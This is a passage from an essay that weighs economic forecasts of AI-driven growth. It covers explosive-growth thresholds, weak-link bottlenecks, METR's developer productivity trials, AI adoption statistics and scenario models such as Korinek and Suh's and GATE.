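where each name stands for the share of tasks in that activity that AI does. The numbers 1, 0.2 and 3.1 measure how quickly returns to research diminish. The 3.1 is Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy, the same estimate as the 0.32 above (1/3.1).

| What AI does | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks in all four | 0.75 | faster, but steady |
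| 15% of tasks in all four | 1.13 | accelerates without limit |
| All general research, nothing else | 0.54 | faster, but steady |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| All software research, 5% of the rest | 1.33 | accelerates without limit |

The threshold is about 13% if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, far below the full automation that Davidson had in mind in 2021. Chips account for most of the difference. Ideas for better chips have become harder to find, but much more slowly than ideas in general, so automating 20% of chip research brings the sum to 1 even with no automation in other sectors.

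Aschenbrenner's claim falls almost exactly on the boundary. Automating all software research gives a sum of 1.00, so whether that is enough depends on whether returns to software research diminish slightly faster or slower than the draft assumes, which it describes as the hardest number to estimate. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* similarly gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could keep AI progress (not GDP) accelerating, compared with 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. A little automation elsewhere moves the economic model well past the boundary. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and 5% of the other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

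The draft's main weakness is that it rules out bottlenecks by assuming that a large enough increase in some tasks can always make up for a lack of others. If AI does 15% of tasks and increases their output a millionfold, total output rises almost eightfold, even if people do no more of the remaining 85% than before. Davidson and colleagues called the resulting threshold "strikingly low". The later version allows for bottlenecks and finds that the result still holds if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, which is mainly a question about AI.

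The equations also ignore delays. They assume that a better chip design speeds up research as soon as someone thinks of it, although a factory may need months to produce the chip. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress would probably stop accelerating once people could no longer shorten each round of improvement. That makes the approach to infinity less likely, though growth could become extremely fast before then.

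If these models are right, explosive growth might come with little warning. The draft finds that by the time automation has doubled the long-run growth rate, it is already well over halfway to the explosive threshold. Growth of 4% in the United States could then be a sign that explosive growth is near, or it could be the moderate outcome that Moll and Imas expect.

### Which premises economists can supply

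Economists can judge whether doubling machines and workers would double output, how much an economy is likely to invest, and how much technology has advanced with research effort. They can also estimate how easily one task replaces another, though so far only from economies in which people do most of the work. Benjamin Jones and Hammond had relevant evidence on these questions, and their criticisms exposed weaknesses.

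But growth theory can't show whether or when AI will be able to do every job, or 15% of research tasks. The $15,000 AI worker depends on software as efficient as the human brain, which is a guess about computer science and neuroscience. The returns to software research are also partly a question for AI researchers. Even the copying argument works only if AI can also run the mines, build the power stations and repair the robots. Some newer models, including Epoch AI's GATE and the one from Anthropic's research institute, let the user choose assumptions of this kind.

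Davidson's 2021 estimate separates the two kinds of premise. He gave a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century, and a chance of more than one third that such AI would cause explosive growth. The progress in AI since then is a reason to raise the first number, but it is much weaker evidence about the second. Someone who is now certain that such AI will arrive this century, but otherwise agrees with Davidson, should put the chance of explosive growth this century at a little over one third.

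## Bottlenecks and the weakest task

In their early draft, Davidson and colleagues could get an explosion from automating about 13% of tasks because they assumed that enough of one task makes up for a lack of another. Economists who doubt that AI will bring very fast growth mostly reject that assumption. They expect the tasks AI can't do to hold back the rest, much as unlimited house designs don't help a builder who is short of bricklayers.

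In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that such bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth, though explosive growth was still possible if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones of Stanford, one of the three, has since developed the argument furthest, and he calls the scarce tasks weak links. His standard example, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty seal.

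### The arithmetic of a scarce task

Economists usually write the argument like this:

Y = (Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is that task's weight (the weights add up to 1), and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, the formula for two tasks becomes

Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂)

Suppose the tasks are designing houses and building them, with equal weights and one unit of each at the start, so that Y is 1. Doubling the designs raises output to 1.33. Ten times as many designs raise it to 1.82, and a hundred times as many to 1.98. Even an infinite number would only double output, because the amount of building doesn't change. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* has a similar example, in which AI writes think-pieces 100 times faster, construction stays the same, and the economy may only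 double.

For the real economy, a forecaster needs only the share of GDP, s, that now goes to the tasks in question. If their output becomes infinite and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, infinite output of tasks worth a share s of GDP would multiply GDP by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer, as Jones (2026) told a reunion at Stanford's business school in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Infinite output of tasks worth 40% of GDP would raise GDP by two thirds. Spread over ten years, that would add about 5 percentage points a year to normal growth.

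| Tasks with infinite output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Tasks worth 40% of GDP | +24% | +67% | +363% |

The result depends at least as much on the elasticity as on what AI can do. It also assumes that the output of the other tasks stays fixed. But if 40% of the economy's work no longer needed people or equipment, those people and equipment could move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved without any loss, the remaining tasks would have two thirds more of both. With σ at 0.5, GDP would then be 2.8 times as large, which over ten years is growth of nearly 11% a year instead of 5%. Few accountants could become nurses or electricians that quickly, so the realistic figure is somewhere in between. Still, the weak-link formula alone doesn't rule out double-digit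 growth.

This may also explain why Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed so widely about the effect of making half of all tasks infinitely productive. With σ at 0.5, output doubles if the freed workers stay idle and quadruples, which was Davidson's answer, if they all move to the remaining tasks.

Nobody has measured σ directly. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values below one. A review of many estimates favours 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 and treats these estimates as upper limits, because firms in the data could also move tasks from people to machines.

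They also give more intuitive evidence from spending on computers. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. People used far more computing, but its price fell so much that they spent a smaller share of their income on it. This happens when σ is below one. If σ were above one, the share would have risen as computers got cheaper.

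### What past automation shows

Jones and Tonetti then used a task model to ask how much American growth since 1950 came from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving while people improve little. They guess that a college graduate today is probably not much better than one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

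They estimate that in the private business sector, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines but automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon runs into weak links, so most growth came from automating more tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half, so the exact share is not settled.

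To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistics office collects. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks things up and writes reports. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in various years. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

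Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". In their own checks, halving the rate of automation that Deep Research reported shrinks the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. If the true rate were that low, the evidence would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. In their January 2026 draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The gap in that draft was at least 5 points in every sector they studied, but by March it was at least 3.

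The second half of the paper simulates the future. It adds an idea production function, so that automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the simulation twice. In one run they continue the historical trends of private business, and in the other they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy behaves like computing |
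|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year, approached very slowly | infinite income around 2060 |

In the slow version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth never sped up. The fast version begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year. Since then the United States has grown that fast only in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic, so the fast version's dates are too early.

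The slow version is little help in predicting the distant future, because its long-run growth rate of 19% is sensitive to a measure of feedback that combines several of the inputs. Growth explodes if this measure is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95, but at 0.90 long-run growth would be only 9%. An estimate based on asking a language model about factories in 1957 isn't precise enough to distinguish between these values. The slow climb over the next few decades is a more reliable prediction, because in the slow version it is almost the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task.

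Despite the bottlenecks, Jones told the Stanford reunion that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. According to the disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on the subject, Anthropic contacted him about a job when the essay was already in proof, and he has worked there since 30 June 2026.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

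Moll and Imas turn the bottleneck argument into a list of assumptions. For AI to bring double-digit growth to advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, they write, five things must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on what AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
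5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

The weak-link formula shows how much automation the first assumption requires. If AI raises average growth from 2% to 10% for ten years, GDP ends up about 2.1 times as large as it would be without AI. The table gives the share of today's GDP that would have to become free and unlimited for that to happen.

| | Freed workers and machines stay idle | They all move to other tasks |
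|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 83% | 41% |
| σ = 0.5 | 53% | 31% |

Even 31% would be an enormous change for an economy in which most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Apart from how quickly firms could adopt the technology, it may not be ready. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that tests of one AI system at a time don't measure whether many systems can coordinate, and that the economy changes only once systems pass certain thresholds of coordination. Imas is now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, so this doubt comes from someone inside the AI industry. A threshold could also mean that the change comes suddenly, which would make slow growth so far a poor guide to later growth.

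In models where investment in AI can also build up, reaching a given growth rate takes less automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, with an elasticity of about 0.6, growth passes 30% once AI does about 50 to 70% of tasks. Stronger bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration. But Epoch AI considers GATE's early growth implausibly fast.

Economic history gives most reason to doubt the second assumption. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by spending. A product that makes up 10% of spending and grows by 50% a year adds 5 percentage points to growth. If it becomes so cheap that it makes up only 2% of spending, the same 50% adds 1 point. This happened to computers. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs that AI can't fully take over, relational goods (where the customer cares that a person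 provides them) and things that depend on scarce physical inputs such as land. Better AI removes only the first of these bottlenecks.

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how the third assumption, about who would buy the output, could fail. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment and lowers the share that people consume. With a smaller consumer market, AI companies earn less from each innovation and may innovate less.

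The problem is real, but its size depends on how fast the economy grows. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total wages would recover once GDP had risen by a third, which takes about two years at 15% growth. Many individuals would still be much worse off, but workers as a group could soon buy as much as before. Demand could therefore keep up if growth is very fast, but not if automation cuts wages without raising output much.

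Weak links also explain why cyber incidents are on the list. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that damaging one link can be very costly, such as by using AI to hack the financial system. With σ at 0.5, infinite software raises GDP by 2%, but losing 90% of software lowers GDP by 15%.

Yet an economy could have serious cyber incidents and still grow by 10% a year. A single attack lowers output once, and growth is faster than usual while the economy recovers. The damage would have to increase by about 2% of GDP every year to reduce 12% growth to less than 10% for a decade. The larger risk to growth is probably that companies become afraid to let AI run anything important.

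Benjamin Jones (2025) addresses the last assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* by applying the weak-link idea to research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did 80% of research tasks instantly and people did the other 20% at their present pace, research would go five times as fast with σ at 0.5. The American estimate given earlier implies that technology would eventually be about 1.7 times as advanced as otherwise, a large gain but not an explosion. Charles Jones similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. That division of labour looks less permanent now that AI is solving open problems in mathematics.

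Explosive technology growth may not be necessary, though. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without TFP growth, output grows by more than 30% a year because AI workers multiply. If AI could replace nearly all labour cheaply, the first three assumptions might be enough.

The five assumptions aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the chance that all five hold. If each had a 70% chance, multiplying would give 17%. But AI that could do almost any job would automate more of the economy, leave fewer messy jobs and do more of the research. Someone who expects such AI soon should therefore see fewer than five separate obstacles, while anyone else would reject the forecast at the first assumption.

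### What GDP may miss

The weak-link formula gives one reason for Moll and Imas's warning that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits. Once something is nearly free, it takes up hardly any of people's spending, so it counts for little in measured growth even if people value it a great deal.

According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), companies often record the cost of training models and refining datasets as an everyday expense rather than an investment, and statisticians treat chips as ordinary parts although much of their value is intellectual property. As a result, GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on equipment, and understate the productivity gains that spread to other firms.

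### Whether the last tasks stay human

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but deny that they will last. Coey points out that in the model, a new idea improves productivity on every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would aim their research at whatever was holding output back. Their incentive to do so would be strong, because under the model's formula, once some tasks become free, all spending goes to the rest. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, which Davidson and colleagues quote in their slides, describes automated AI engineers "solving all the remaining bottlenecks".

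But the incentive is old. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of an economy's spending. Anyone who had found a way to automate construction or child care since then would have become very rich, yet both still need a lot of workers. Incentives alone haven't been enough, so Coey's argument requires AI to be better at removing bottlenecks than earlier technology was.

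Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, and let AI change how hard it is to find new ideas. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Digital workers would help only if they could do the scarce tasks, so a million more AI programmers would make little difference to an economy short of electricians.

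Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones about this. In the fast version of Jones's newer simulations, presented in May, growth reaches 13% by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30% by then. He thinks the elasticity that slows growth in the model stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He therefore looks at how fast automation is going and when general-purpose robots will arrive, which he expects around 2030. He reads Jones and Tonetti's slow version as implying that the robots arrive in the 2040s or later. He thinks energy will be the limit once they do. But energy would then be a weak link too, so the elasticity would matter again, at a much higher level of output.

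McCluskey argues against using past automation as a guide because AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, from systems built for a single task to systems whose learning carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. If people do 19% of tasks today and that share falls at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, it will take about 50 years to reach 8%. At 10% a year, it would take less than nine. Seventy years of history provide good evidence about the 1.7% rate but almost none about whether AI will raise it to 10%.

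His evidence for the faster rate is weaker. He relies on METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks, and thinks the pattern extends to physical tasks. But the pattern didn't hold even for the freelance computer projects mentioned earlier. McCluskey cites two research projects on robot dexterity as signs that software is overcoming the limits of the hardware. Jones, on the other side, cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 desert race for robot vehicles. Neither example shows when a robot will be able to rewire an old house.

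Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing five tasks for at least several decades: rewiring a house, calming a confused patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030, AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

The examples are weak links for different reasons. Professional sport will stay human because spectators want to watch people, and economists can study such preferences as well as anyone. Whether kindergartens are automated depends partly on what parents will accept and the law will allow. But whether a machine can find the wires behind a wall and replace them safely is a robotics question, which economists can't answer with growth theory and about which they have no special evidence.

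AI researchers can get such questions wrong too. Jones notes that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job includes many tasks besides reading scans. Hinton knew how well AI would read images but not what else radiologists do. Someone who studies occupations could have described those other tasks, but could not have predicted when AI would be able to do them.

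Jones and Tonetti don't claim to know which tasks will stay human. Their historical data can't show what happens in the long run, so they model three cases: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the fast version, the first case leads to infinite income before 2060, while the second eventually slows growth to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. The bottleneck argument is sound economics in either case, but to forecast slow growth from it, someone must first judge how long AI will be unable to do the last few per cent of tasks.

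## Adoption, where both fields have misjudged

AI's ability to do a task adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses AI for that task. Economists expect adoption to be slow because it was slow for earlier technologies. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit from electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. Much larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, though that often required a new building. Similarly, firms invested heavily in computers from the 1970s, but the American productivity boom didn't begin until the 1990s.

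AI researchers answer that an electric motor can't redesign a factory. An AI that could do a whole job would read the company's documents and ask colleagues questions, as a new employee does, and firms already know how to take on new employees. It could also do much of its own installation, such as writing the software that connects it to the firm's records. Aschenbrenner calls such a system a "drop-in remote worker". He adds that weaker systems take so much effort to install that firms may still be installing them when the drop-in worker arrives, and the economic effect could then jump. If so, slow adoption today doesn't rule out very fast adoption later.

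The two views predict different things about firms that already use AI. If reorganisation takes most of the time, a firm's gains should keep growing long after it gets the tool, new organisations should gain more than old ones, and speeding up one stage of work should create a backlog at the next. If capable AI needs little reorganisation, gains should come soon after a better model does, in old firms as well as new ones. More of the gain on individual tasks should also reach the finished product with each more autonomous generation of tools. Software is the best place to test these predictions, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record what they do.

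### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

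The programmers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they chose their own tools, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers earned $150 an hour, reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. The tasks took two hours on average.

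METR also collected forecasts of the result from 34 economists, mostly academics and doctoral students at leading departments, and from 54 machine-learning experts at AI companies and universities. The forecasters received a detailed description of the trial and the projects. METR offered about a third of them up to $100 and the rest up to $50, depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

| | Change in time when programmers could use AI |
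|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the economists expected about 37 minutes with AI, but it took about 71. With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the forecasts.

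Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI, they knew their code very well, and the projects were large and complex. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked and was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

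They also had preliminary evidence from AI agents working alone on several of the same projects. The agents often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that only ran the code might count such a change as a success, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

Neither group's expertise helped it here. Both may have relied on the same earlier experiments, which found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on set exercises. Their forecasts of 38% and 39% are in the middle of that range. Economists who are cautious about GDP were evidently not cautious about a single task. Acemoglu's assumed saving of 27% is lower than these forecasts but was still much too high for these programmers.

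### What the second trial changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that, unlike in the first trial, tasks took less time with AI, 18% less for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. The plausible ranges for the change in time are −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

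METR considers both numbers unreliable, because the programmers who valued AI most were the hardest to study. More of them now refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

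The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, among other designs. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and no reliable number has replaced it yet. A 38% saving is at the edge of the range for the returning programmers, so the forecasters may have been wrong mainly about timing, but the data are too weak to tell.

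Asking people directly is easier, but the first trial gives reason to distrust their answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and its programmers also felt faster when they were slower. METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

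### From written code to software that people use

Faster coding raises output only if it leads to more or better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether it does, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The paper compares each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

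| Measure | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in general, so human review limits how much extra AI output raises releases.

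The newer tools haven't reduced this loss. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With all three generations of tools, the effect on commits is five times as large, but the effect on releases is only three times as large. Economists would expect this if people remain the bottleneck. It doesn't test the drop-in worker, though, because none of these tools does the whole job.

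Users have benefited even less, as far as the data show. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves. That could matter, because 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI.

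*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year and put no limit on the use of AI tools. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21 a month to 44. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

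He and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.5 to 2.1 times the earlier rate. The lower figure comes from comparing programmers before and after they adopted AI, with their colleagues as a control. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it.

The details mostly fit the economists' account. Programmers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the gain came with further use. AI users showed no clear additional gain over non-users after any of three major model releases, although few non-users remained for comparison. Output rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, much as new factories gained most from electric motors.

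But the reorganisation took months instead of decades, and AI did part of it. As the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the company expanded automated review from 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. In this small example, AI relieved a bottleneck it had created. The steady reversal rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it could miss defects that build up slowly. He and colleagues also consider the company a nearly ideal case, so most firms should expect less.

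Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how faster coding affects AI research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is hard to believe when lines of code rise 17-fold and releases rise only 30%. Still, researchers write much of their code to run experiments rather than to release it, so counting releases would also be a poor measure.

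### What the adoption figures count

Adoption rates published in 2026 range from under 20% to almost 90%, mainly because the surveys cover different people and measure different things. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within the next six months.

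These figures aren't directly comparable with those from before November 2025, because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function, which includes drafting emails (Federal Reserve, 2026). Firms' plans have predicted near-term adoption fairly well. In early 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June.

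The bureau's main figure counts a two-person plumbing firm the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that they employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer functions, such as sales. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), employees report how often they use AI at work, while in the McKinsey survey, mostly managers and executives answer questions about their whole organisation.

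| Source | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, to May 2026 | A business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | An employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | An employee uses AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | An organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |

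The share of work hours spent using AI is more useful for a growth forecast than the share of workers who use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of workers in a national survey in May used generative AI for their jobs, but that this use accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would therefore have taken 8.5 without it, a saving of 26%, which is almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed.

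Multiplying the 2.2% by his labour share gives a TFP gain of about 1.2%, nearly twice what he expected in ten years. Workers reported the 2.2% three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. But such reports can be wrong, as METR's programmers were about whether AI was saving them time at all. Workers may also spend the saved time on breaks or less valuable tasks, which would make the gain in output smaller.

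Workers report larger gains from AI than company accounts show. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had increased their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Productivity can rise without raising profits, since competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Gallup's results are harder to explain that way. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees said it had improved their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Most of these organisations seem to have adopted AI without reorganising work around it.

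### The worse habit so far

Inferring workplace results from demonstrations has misled people more than comparing AI with older technologies has. It led forecasters to expect that AI would cut task time by nearly 40% in METR's trial. Anyone who reasoned this way after seeing AI write 17 times as much code would also have expected programmers to release far more software than they did. AI researchers are more prone to this mistake because they see more demonstrations, but the economists who made forecasts for METR's trial made it too.

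AI adoption has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggested. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, half of American employees had used AI at work, and one willing company had reorganized its work in ten months. But the comparison was right that getting more output from a new tool is a separate step from using it, and takes longer.

This ranking could change, because the comparison holds only while people are responsible for the next stage of the work. If AI took over review, release and later stages, the history of electric motors would be a poor guide, and an economist who relied on it could miss the change. Early signs would be larger gains in old code, or releases rising nearly as fast as commits. Neither had appeared by spring 2026, when both studies of programmers' output ended, but several stronger models have come out since.

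A ten-year forecast has to assume some delay between AI capability and economic output. A forty-year delay, like electricity's, is hard to reconcile with how quickly people have taken up AI. A software company with no limit on its AI tools took ten months, so that figure is closer to a minimum than an average. For ordinary firms, a delay of several years seems the most defensible assumption, though there is a real chance it will shrink as AI learns to do more of the installation.

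## Models that take capability as an adjustable input

Even after settling how long adoption takes, economists need an assumption about what AI will be able to do by 2030 or 2040, and some now let the model's user choose it. Korinek explains in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that he turned to scenarios because the course and timing of AI progress are so uncertain. A model of this kind lets AI researchers and economists each change their own field's assumptions without changing the other's, though it can't predict how fast the economy will grow.

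### Korinek and Suh's complexity threshold

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide jobs into very small tasks, such as noticing that a student looks confused, and rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity, which rises exponentially, as computing power has. The model's user chooses how human work is distributed along this scale. Some tasks always remain for people if the complexity of human work has no upper limit, but if the brain's finite computing power sets a limit, machines reach it on a definite date.

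Output is then

Y = A·[K^((σ−1)/σ)·Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share left to people shrinks by 1% a year and output grows by about 2%. In the two AGI scenarios it falls to zero in 20 years or in five, the two ends of a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Growth then settles at

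(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 18% a year

Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η is people's reluctance to let consumption vary over time. The date of AGI determines when the economy speeds up, but the 18% growth rate comes entirely from economic assumptions, since nothing in the formula describes AI. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8%.

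In Korinek and Suh's extensions, if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital stops accumulating and growth eventually ends. If machines automate research as well as production, output becomes infinite within a finite time. So the same assumption, that AI will do everything, can lead to stagnation, 18% growth or an explosion in output.

The fall in wages depends less on the details. Without progress in research, full automation brings wages down to what a machine earns, no matter how much people save. Wages reach that level before automation is complete, once the automated share reaches K/(K + L), a threshold that does not depend on σ. With the calibrated values, wages end up about 64% below their starting level. (The earlier 85% fall comes from a separate example with more capital.) If AI also improves technology, wages can recover and keep rising.

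### GATE

In Korinek and Suh's model, the threshold rises on its own. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds an account of how spending increases capability. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, considers its main contribution to be combining AI development, automation and growth in one model.

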